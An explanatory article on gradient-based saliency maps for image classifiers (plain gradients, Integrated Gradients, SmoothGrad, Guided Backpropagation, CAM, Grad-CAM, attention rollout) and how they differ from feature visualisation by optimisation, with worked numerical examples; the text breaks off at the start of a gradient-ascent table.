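# Saliency maps for image classifiers and how they differ from feature visualisation by optimisation

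## Image classifiers, gradients and two questions about them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "husky" or "soup bowl". Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell why a picture received its label just by reading those parameters. Saliency maps and feature visualisation are two ways to find part of the explanation. A saliency map gives each pixel of one input image a value for its importance to the classifier's output. Feature visualisation generates a new image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. The two methods are easy to confuse because, in their basic forms, both use the derivative of some quantity in the network with respect to the pixels.

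### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a greyscale photograph as a grid of numbers, typically from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour photograph has three grids, one each for red, green and blue. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) teaches with ResNet-18, a common classifier that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its input is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers, and it uses about 11.7 million parameters to compute a label from them.

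ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, built from small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, nine per colour, and the same 27 apply at every position. The sums form a new grid, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern appears, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each number in the grid is the activation of one unit. A layer has many filters and so produces many channels, and each filter in the next layer runs over all of those channels. Between layers, pooling steps shrink the grids, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. Units in later layers therefore depend on larger areas of the picture and on combinations of earlier patterns.

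After the sums comes a step that looks trivial. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u).$$

Without a step like this, a deep stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Birchfield demonstrates this on a toy problem, distinguishing points in a disk from points in a ring around it. A single weighted sum trained by gradient descent ended at 50% accuracy, which is chance. With four ReLU units between the input and the output, accuracy reached 100%.

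Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, also classifies images very well if it first trains on enough data. Their vision transformer divides an image into square patches, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each holding 768 numbers. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the network turns each patch into a vector by a linear projection, adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position, and includes one extra vector, the class token. Attention layers then mix information between all these vectors, and the network predicts the label from the final state of the class token. Gradient methods still apply despite the different internal layout, because they only need the output to be a differentiable function of the pixels, as it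 is in a convolutional network.

In both kinds of network the last layer returns one raw number per class, the class score or logit. The softmax function turns the scores $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

Suppose a network with three classes gives "husky" a score of 5, "Shih-tzu" 3 and "soup bowl" 1. The probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. If the Shih-tzu score falls to 1 and the other scores stay the same, the probability of "husky" rises to 96%, although the network has detected no more evidence of a husky. It matters whether a method differentiates the probability or the raw score, because only the probability depends on the scores of the competing classes.

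### Derivatives for training and derivatives for explanation

Training sets a network's weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the current outputs are from the correct labels, backpropagation computes the derivative of that loss with respect to every weight, and the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation is the chain rule applied layer by layer from the output backwards.

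The chain rule works just as well for the pixels. Take a network so small that it has two pixels, one ReLU unit and one score:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad S = 3h.$$

With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the unit's activation $h$ is 1.5 and the score is 4.5. Training uses the derivatives of the score with respect to the weights. The derivative is $3x_1 = 3$ for the weight that equals 2 and $h = 1.5$ for the weight that equals 3. Both depend on the pixel values. The derivatives with respect to the pixels come from the same backward pass but depend on the weights. They are $3 \times 2 = 6$ for the first pixel and $3 \times (-1) = -3$ for the second. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.06, and brightening the second by the same amount would lower it by 0.03.

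If the pixels are instead 0.2 and 1, the sum inside the ReLU is −0.6, so the unit outputs zero and both pixel derivatives are zero. Backpropagation passes a derivative through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive. So a pixel's derivative can be zero at one image and large at another, even with the same weights.

The input gradient is the set of derivatives of a class score, or of any other unit's activation, with respect to the pixels. Neither saliency maps nor feature visualisation changes the network's weights. For a basic saliency map, a program computes the input gradient once for a given photograph and displays its size at each pixel. For feature visualisation, the program adds a small multiple of the gradient to an image, recomputes the gradient for the altered image, and repeats.

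### Which pixels mattered, and what a unit responds to

*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes two main threads in research on how neural networks work, attribution and feature visualisation. Attribution is about which parts of a particular input were responsible for the output, and saliency maps are attribution for images. Feature visualisation is about what kind of image the network, or a part of it such as a unit, channel, layer or class score, responds to. It doesn't need a photograph as input.

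Answering one question can leave the other unanswered. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit from GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. A saliency map for that unit on a photograph of a car could correctly mark the bodywork without showing that the unit also responds to animal faces. Conversely, a generated picture full of cat faces and car doors does not show which of the two activated the unit in a particular street scene.

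Attribution also needs a more specific question than "Why husky?". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that researchers still have no consensus on what a saliency map is for, and separates "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". A gradient method answers the first question with the gradient of the husky score, and the second with the gradient of the husky score minus the Shih-tzu score. A patch of fur that raises both scores equally would stand out in the first map but not appear in the second.

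The terminology has never been consistent. *Feature Visualization* notes that some authors had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and "feature relevance" among the other names for much the same thing. In vision research, "saliency map" also means a map of the places in a picture that people look at first. Researchers build those maps from eye-tracking recordings or train models to predict them, and the maps need not involve a classifier.

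### Where the two methods came from

The optimisation method came first, by about six months. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wanted to see what units beyond the first layer compute. A first-layer unit is easy to inspect because its weights form a small picture. For deeper units, they started with random pixels and repeatedly moved the image along the gradient of the unit's activation, rescaling it after every step to keep its overall magnitude fixed, until the activation had nearly stopped rising. They named the technique activation maximization.

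Erhan and colleagues used networks that were small by later standards, on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 by 12. They ran the optimisation from nine random starting points per unit, and most runs produced roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a unit in the third layer is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have many separate peaks. They acknowledged that they might have been lucky, or that the result might hold only for networks like theirs. The GoogLeNet unit that responds to both animals and cars suggests they were right to be cautious.

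Using the gradient to explain a single decision goes back to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009). Existing feature-selection methods could rank inputs by their usefulness across a whole dataset. To explain why one data point got its label, Baehrens and colleagues proposed the gradient of the class probability at that point. In their most persuasive example, they trained a model on counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Epoxide groups generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic", but the gradients showed an exception that a single ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden. For steroids, the gradient for these groups was just below zero, consistent with an established finding that steroids are immune to this effect.

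Baehrens and colleagues also tried the method on 16 by 16 scans of handwritten twos and eights. For a two, the gradient showed the missing strokes that would make it an eight. They then altered the digits in equal steps along the gradient. Some of the twos turned into eights, but some of the eights never became twos. This procedure is nearly the same as feature visualisation, except that they computed the gradient only once, at the original digit, and kept moving in that direction.

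Their paper also contains an early warning that the gradient of the class probability is zero where that probability is at its maximum, so a point in the middle of its class can get an empty explanation. Second derivatives help if the probability curves away from the peak, but not if it is flat all around.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) brought the two lines of work together, applying both to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. For the first technique, which they credited to Erhan and colleagues, they generated an image that scored highly for a chosen class. For the second, they ran a single backward pass for a given photograph and turned the result into a saliency map, noting that Baehrens and colleagues had done something similar. They explained that a saliency map is specific to one photograph,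 while the generated image isn't tied to any. Unlike Baehrens and colleagues, they differentiated the raw class score rather than the class probability. A class's probability can rise because the other classes' scores fall, as in the husky example, and when they tried optimising probabilities, the generated images were poor.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map that highlights the dog in a photograph can look right even if the network used something else to classify the image. Researchers therefore distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They were writing about language models, but the definitions also apply to image classifiers. For saliency maps, *Faithful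 Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines faithfulness as identifying every region with a substantial influence on the output, and no others.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. In some versions of the data, they added a coloured square in the upper-left corner that predicted the label. The square was a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. The networks came to rely on it. For such a network, a map that highlights an empty-looking corner of a picture of a shirt is faithful but implausible.

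Dembinsky and colleagues then added a penalty during training that pushed the gradient maps onto the garment. Across the kinds of cue they tried, the share of the map that fell on the garment rose by as much as 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on test images where the cue no longer matched the label improved by at most 1.6 points on average. The networks therefore depended on the cue only a little less, although their maps looked much more plausible. Training instead on images that showed only the garment raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the plausibility of the maps less.

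Inspecting maps by eye therefore cannot settle whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. They would also keep human labels of the "right" region out of any test of faithfulness, because such labels record what a model ought to use rather than what it does use. But they object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always disagree on some inputs, and anyone who searches for a counterexample to a method will probably find one. They would rather know how faithful a method is, on which models and for which kinds of input.

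## How a gradient saliency map is computed

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues introduced the simplest way to compute a gradient saliency map, and nearly every later variant changes one step of it. The method takes a trained classifier, a photograph and a choice of class.

### One pass forward, one pass back

The program first runs the photograph through the network to produce the class scores. During this forward pass, the program stores which ReLUs had a positive input and which position held the maximum in each pooling block, because the derivatives depend on both.

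The user then picks a class score $S_c$, usually the highest one. A map for "Shih-tzu" on a photograph of a husky is equally valid and shows where small changes would affect the Shih-tzu score. A single backward pass through all the layers computes the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to the pixel values. For a colour image, this gives three derivatives per pixel.

Two more steps turn these numbers into a picture. The program drops the signs, then keeps the largest of the three colour values at each pixel:

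$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|.$$

A pixel with derivatives of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue gets the value 0.7, the largest of the three magnitudes. Simonyan and colleagues computed maps for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged them, so their published maps are somewhat smoother than maps from a single pass.

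Dropping the gradient's sign loses information, but it can make sense for photographs, where the sign may depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues gave an example in *SmoothGrad* (2017): a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, although both are balls. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, because a positive gradient there does indicate evidence for the class. They also found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless the program caps these outliers, for example at the 99th percentile, the map can come out almost entirely black.

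### Why use the derivative?

Simonyan and colleagues started from a classifier simple enough to need no explanation method. In a linear model, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c.$$

Here the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters to the class. A deep network has no such list of weights, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Close to a particular photograph $I_0$, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network with a linear model:

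$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^T (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Collecting the constants into $b = S_c(I_0) - w^T I_0$ gives $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, the same form as before. A saliency map therefore shows the weights of a linear approximation to the network near the image $I_0$. In a network made only of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, this approximation is exact until the image changes enough to switch a ReLU on or off or to change which input is the maximum in a pooling window.

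Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted the map as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, which is a reasonable guess about trained networks but doesn't follow from the mathematics.

Take an "image" of three pixels and the score

$$S = 2x_1 + x_2^2 - x_3.$$

The derivatives are $2$, $2x_2$ and $-1$. At the image $(0.5, 1, 0.2)$ the gradient is $(2, 2, -1)$ and the saliency map is $(2, 2, 1)$. Only the second derivative depends on the image, and it would be 0.2 if $x_2$ were 0.1. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.01 increases the score by 0.0201, close to the gradient's estimate of 0.02. Lowering $x_2$ from 1 to 0 reduces the score by 1, but the gradient's estimate is a drop of 2.

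The map shows how sensitive the class score is to small changes in each pixel, which is different from how much each pixel contributed to the score. In this example, the first two pixels each add 1 and the third subtracts 0.2, giving a score of 1.8. Yet the third pixel is half as bright in the map as the first, and the map does not show that it lowered the score.

### Finding objects with the map

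Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps mark the right part of the picture by using them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Entrants had to name the object and draw a box around it, with five guesses per image. The maps alone were not enough to place the box, because they might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. So the team treated the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background, and fitted a colour model to each group. The GraphCut segmentation algorithm then used these models to assign every pixel to object or background. The team drew the box around the largest connected group of object pixels.

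This gave an error of 46.4% on the test set, against 29.9% for the winner. The winning system was trained on hand-drawn boxes, while Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained only on image labels. Their entry from the year before, which was trained on boxes but used older, hand-designed features, had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

The result shows that a network trained only to name objects also carries information about where they are, and that one backward pass can recover some of it. It is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, because the colour segmentation contributed to the result and the challenge's scoring favours covering the whole object, whether or not the network used all of it.

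### Saturation

A pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrated this with a network that has two inputs and computes

$$y = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

At $(1, 1)$ the sum is 2, well past the point where the output stops rising, or saturates. Small changes to either pixel have no effect on the output, so both derivatives are zero and the saliency map is blank, even though setting both pixels to zero would take the output from 1 to 0. Covering one pixel at a time doesn't show that the pixels matter either, because the output stays at 1 as long as the other pixel is on. Something similar could happen in a photograph of a dog if either ear alone were enough for the classifier to recognise it.

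Several variants try to measure contribution instead of sensitivity. The cheapest is gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear model, the product is exactly what each pixel adds to the score. In the three-pixel example it is $(1, 2, -0.2)$, which is correct for the first and third pixels but double the true contribution of the second, so the values sum to 2.8 instead of 1.8. Unlike the basic map, it shows that the third pixel counted against the class.

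Multiplying the gradient by the input gives zero importance to any pixel whose value is zero, whatever its gradient. As Smilkov and colleagues observed, if black is coded as zero, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Which pixels have the value zero depends on the preprocessing. Simonyan and colleagues' network took images with the training average subtracted, so zero meant average brightness, not black. The multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the map, which makes the map look sharper even if the gradient has no edges there.

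Gradient times input doesn't solve saturation, since multiplying a zero gradient by the input still gives zero. It also jumps at thresholds. Shrikumar and colleagues considered a single unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. As $x$ rises past 10, gradient times input goes from zero to slightly more than 10, even though the output has barely changed.

### Following the gradient from a baseline

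Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by adding up gradients over a whole range of images. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black one, and moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

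With a black baseline, the method gradually brightens the photograph from black, averages each pixel's derivative over the resulting images, and multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel. In the saturated example, the images along the line are $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Each derivative is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, where the pixels sum to 1, and 0 after that. The average is therefore 0.5, and each pixel gets $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

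The two values add up to 1, which is the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. The values sum to this difference for any image and baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In the three-pixel example with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 1, -0.2)$, which sums to the score of 1.8.

A program can't compute the integral exactly, so it adds up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, which makes the method that many times slower than computing a basic map. If the attributions don't add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, the program needs more steps.

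Two attribution methods can divide the credit differently even when their attributions add up to the same correct total. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

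The attributions also depend on the baseline. A black pixel in the photograph has $x_i - x_i' = 0$ with a black baseline, so a black ball still receives no attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that the early part of the fade consists of images unlike anything in the training data, so training has not constrained the network's gradients there. Other options are a blurred copy of the photograph, the average training image, or many training images used as separate baselines, with the results averaged. Each defines absence differently and can divide the same total differently among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that an image of random noise would also signify that no object is present, and that black may simply give cleaner pictures of edges, which is a reason based on the map's appearance.

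Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, also compares the image with a reference input but needs only one backward pass. It replaces the derivative at each ReLU with the change in the unit's output from its reference value, divided by the corresponding change in its input. In the saturated example, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 at the reference to −1 at the image, and the output goes from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, and each pixel again receives 0.5.

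Sundararajan and colleagues objected that DeepLIFT can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. Their example compares

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

$f$ and $g$ always agree, and both equal 1 at $(3, 1)$. With a zero reference, the ratio rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the pixels in $f$ but 2 and −1 in $g$. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it depends only on gradients of the overall function. The objection is persuasive if an explanation is meant to show which inputs affect the output. Someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at that output might accept the difference.

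### Averaging out the noise

Basic saliency maps of photographs look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates too quickly to be informative at a single point. They gradually added a random noise pattern to one image, keeping it too faint for a person to tell the first and last versions apart. The network classified every version correctly, yet the derivatives for one pixel changed sharply from version to version.

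Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the results:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \epsilon_m), \qquad \epsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference. The same averaging works with Integrated Gradients or any other gradient method.

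The formula averages signed derivatives, but Sarpong and Commey's survey defines SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average. If a pixel's derivative is +1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1. Sarpong and Commey show that, under mild conditions, the signed version estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose output for each image is the original network's average output over noisy copies of that image. The absolute version isn't the gradient of any smoothed network.

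Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, which tests how plausible they look. In 200 randomly chosen images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, meaning that they highlighted the object more and the background less. Smilkov and colleagues also raised the possibility that the scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would remove part of the explanation.

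### Changing the rule at the ReLUs

Altering the backward pass can also give a cleaner picture. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had done this with the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, which runs a network in reverse from one unit to show the pattern in the image that activated it. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this reverse pass is the same as ordinary backpropagation at convolutional and max-pooling layers and differs only at the ReLUs.

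Let $u$ be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ down if $u$ was positive, DeconvNet does so if $R$ itself is positive, and Guided Backpropagation, introduced by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), requires both. The table shows what each rule passes down in four cases, where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

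| Method | Signal passed down | $u=2$, $R=0.5$ | $u=-1$, $R=0.5$ | $u=3$, $R=-0.4$ | $u=-2$, $R=-0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $R \cdot \mathbf{1}(u>0)$ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | $R \cdot \mathbf{1}(R>0)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | $R \cdot \mathbf{1}(u>0) \cdot \mathbf{1}(R>0)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Backpropagation addresses a weakness in DeconvNet that Springenberg and colleagues found when they built networks without max pooling. DeconvNet's ReLU rule does not use the forward pass, so its reconstruction depends on the photograph only through the stored positions of the pooling maxima. Without pooling, it does not depend on the photograph at all. This did little harm in early layers, where each unit responds to more or less one pattern. Units in higher layers respond to many different images, and DeconvNet no longer produced recognisable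 structure for them. Adding the condition on $u$ makes the reconstruction depend on the photograph again.

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation produce very sharp maps, often sharper than those of any other gradient method. However, the maps are no longer gradients of anything the network calculates, and they leave out evidence against the class. Neither method helps with saturation. In the two-pixel example, the signal reaching the ReLU is −1, so both methods set it to zero. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later variant, RectGrad, that passes the signal only where its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. The user sets this threshold as a percentile of those products within the layer, and so effectively decides how much of the map to remove.

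Guided Backpropagation's sharp maps can also mislead. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that its maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" were nearly identical for a photograph of a dog and a cat. Sarpong and Commey list Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet as failing tests of whether a map changes when the network's weights are randomised. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass these tests.

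### Maps from the last convolutional layer

Class activation mapping, or CAM, avoids grainy pixel gradients by stopping at the last convolutional layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling reduces each channel to one number, its average over all positions, and each class score is a weighted sum of these averages. If $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $w_k^c$ is that channel's weight for class $c$, and the grid has $Z$ positions, the map is

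$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k.$$

This map has an exact relation to the score. Writing out the score and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k \right) = b_c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j).$$

The average of the map equals the class score minus the bias $b_c$. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and wrote pooling as a sum instead of an average, so their map adds up to the score.

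Consider a 2 by 2 grid with two channels. The first has an activation of 4 at the top left and zeros elsewhere. The second has an activation of 2 at the top right and another 2 at the bottom left. With weights of 3 and −1 and no bias, the map is

$$M_c = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & -2 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its average is $8/4 = 2$. Both channel averages are 1, so the score is also $3 \times 1 - 1 \times 1 = 2$.

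The identity applies to positions in the last layer, not to pixels. In Zhou and colleagues' version of VGG, a widely used convolutional network, the map was 14 by 14, and they enlarged it to the size of the photograph. Each cell then covers a block of pixels, but the units at that position may have responded to a much larger area. Enlarging the map therefore assumes that the evidence lay in the part of that area that the cell covers.

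CAM maps differ clearly between classes. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below. CAM also located objects more accurately than Simonyan and colleagues' pixel gradients. On the ImageNet validation images, the top-five localisation error for VGG was 45.1% with CAM and 51.5% with gradients. On the test set, a modified GoogLeNet with CAM had an error of 42.9%, which fell to 37.1% after Zhou and colleagues tuned how they chose the boxes. The ordinary GoogLeNet, trained with boxes, had an error of 26.7%.

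The disadvantage is that most networks don't end this way. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers and retrain, which usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. The map then explains the modified network rather than the original.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed this restriction with Grad-CAM. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer and averages it over positions to obtain a weight for each channel:

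$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L_c(i,j) = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k \right).$$

Any differentiable layers can follow, so the method also works for image captioning and visual question answering networks. If the network ends in global average pooling, each derivative equals $w_k^c / Z$, so Grad-CAM's weights are CAM's weights divided by $Z$. Rescaling the map for display removes the effect of this constant. The maps can still differ because Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In the 2 by 2 example, Grad-CAM gives 3 at the top left and zero everywhere else, so its map doesn't show which two places lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because maps without it sometimes highlighted other objects and were worse at localisation.

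Grad-CAM had a top-five localisation error of 46.4% on an unmodified VGG network. This was slightly worse than CAM's error, but there was no loss of classification accuracy. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. The product can show a cat's stripes and leave out the dog beside it, but its detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, so it also has that method's faults.

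Averaging the gradient over positions can hide evidence too. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 in two places, with a derivative of +4 in one and −4 in the other. The derivatives average to zero, so the channel adds nothing to the Grad-CAM map. A later method, HiResCAM, would highlight the first place because it multiplies each activation by its own derivative before summing over channels. This is in effect gradient times input, with the last convolutional layer as the input.

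### Vision transformers

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad work on a vision transformer without modification. The CAM methods have to be adapted because they need a grid of activations, which a transformer doesn't have in the same form. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the 2026 study of breast MRI, describes the usual solution of treating the vectors for the image patches as that grid. The 196 patches form a 14 by 14 arrangement, and each component of the patch vectors takes the place of a channel in the Grad-CAM formula.

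Transformers also allow maps based on attention weights, which convolutional networks lack. These weights set how much information each vector in an attention layer takes from itself and the others. The simplest attention map shows how much weight the class token, the vector from which the network predicts the label, gives to each patch in the last layer. But earlier layers have already mixed information between patches, so the vector at one position may contain evidence from other patches.

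Attention rollout tries to trace this exchange. Let $A^{(l)}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, with one row for each receiving vector. Rollout averages each matrix with the identity matrix $I$, because every vector also carries its previous state forward, and multiplies the results from the last layer back to the first:

$$\tilde{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(L)} + I\big) \cdots \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(1)} + I\big).$$

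The map is the class token's row of $\tilde{A}$. In an example with two layers and two patches, the class token gives itself a weight of 0.2 in both layers. It gives patches 1 and 2 weights of 0.6 and 0.2 in the first layer, and 0.2 and 0.6 in the last. In the first layer, patch 1 attends only to itself, while patch 2 divides its attention equally between the two patches. Rollout then gives about 0.36 to patch 1 and 0.29 to patch 2, whereas the last layer alone gives patch 2 three times the weight of patch 1.

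Rollout leaves out everything a transformer does outside its attention layers, and it produces the same map for every class. Sarpong and Commey point out that different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, so the weights don't directly measure importance. Newer methods therefore use the class score again. Gradient Attention Rollout includes the score's gradients when it combines the attention matrices. Transformer relevance propagation instead passes the score backwards through both the attention and the feed-forward parts, keeping the total constant at each layer.

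*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares seven attention and gradient methods on a transformer model that classifies three-dimensional breast scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The model uses one transformer to process each slice and another to combine the slices. Each attention map therefore covers only a single slice, and the researchers had to weight the maps by the attention that the second transformer gave to each slice. The gradient methods didn't need this weighting because they start from the final prediction.

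To compare the maps, the researchers removed patches from the most to the least salient and tracked the model's confidence in its answer. A lower average confidence indicates a better map. Random removal scored 0.51, attention rollout 0.41, and both Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout 0.34. The researchers then averaged the gradient maps over all three classes to remove the class-specific information that attention lacks. Gradient Attention Rollout then scored 0.41, the same as plain attention rollout, and Grad-CAM scored 0.48, which is worse. Much of the gradient methods' advantage here seems to come from targeting a particular class. The study covers a single model that classified only 57% of its 116 test cases correctly, so the ranking could differ for other models or data.

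## How feature visualisation and DeepDream optimise an image

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, recomputes the input gradient hundreds or thousands of times as the image changes, whereas a basic saliency map needs it only once.

### The objective and the loop

To visualise a class, Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image $I$ that solves

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2.$$

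Here $\lVert I \rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values. The second term is a regulariser, a penalty or constraint that keeps the optimised image from filling with unnatural patterns. This one discourages extreme pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

No formula gives the solution for a deep network, so a program approaches it by gradient ascent:

1. Choose a start image, such as all zeros or random noise.
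2. Run the image forward through the network to compute the score.
3. Run backward to get the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel.
4. Add a small multiple of that gradient to the image, less the pull of the penalty.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

With a step size of $\eta$, step 4 is

$$I \leftarrow I + \eta \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - 2\lambda I \right).$$

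Simonyan and colleagues started from zeros, which for their network meant the average training image, and added that average back at the end. Their pictures often combined several aspects of an object. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that the problem is generally not convex, so the loop finds at best a local peak. Starting from a different image can therefore produce a different picture.

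### Two steps on three pixels

The three-pixel score from the previous section, $S = 2x_1 + x_2^2 - x_3$, has the saliency map $(2, 2, 1)$ at the image $(0.5, 1, 0.2)$. Gradient ascent from the same image, with steps of size 0.1 and no penalty, goes as follows.

| Step | Image | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 1, 0.2) | (2, 2, −1) | 1.8 |
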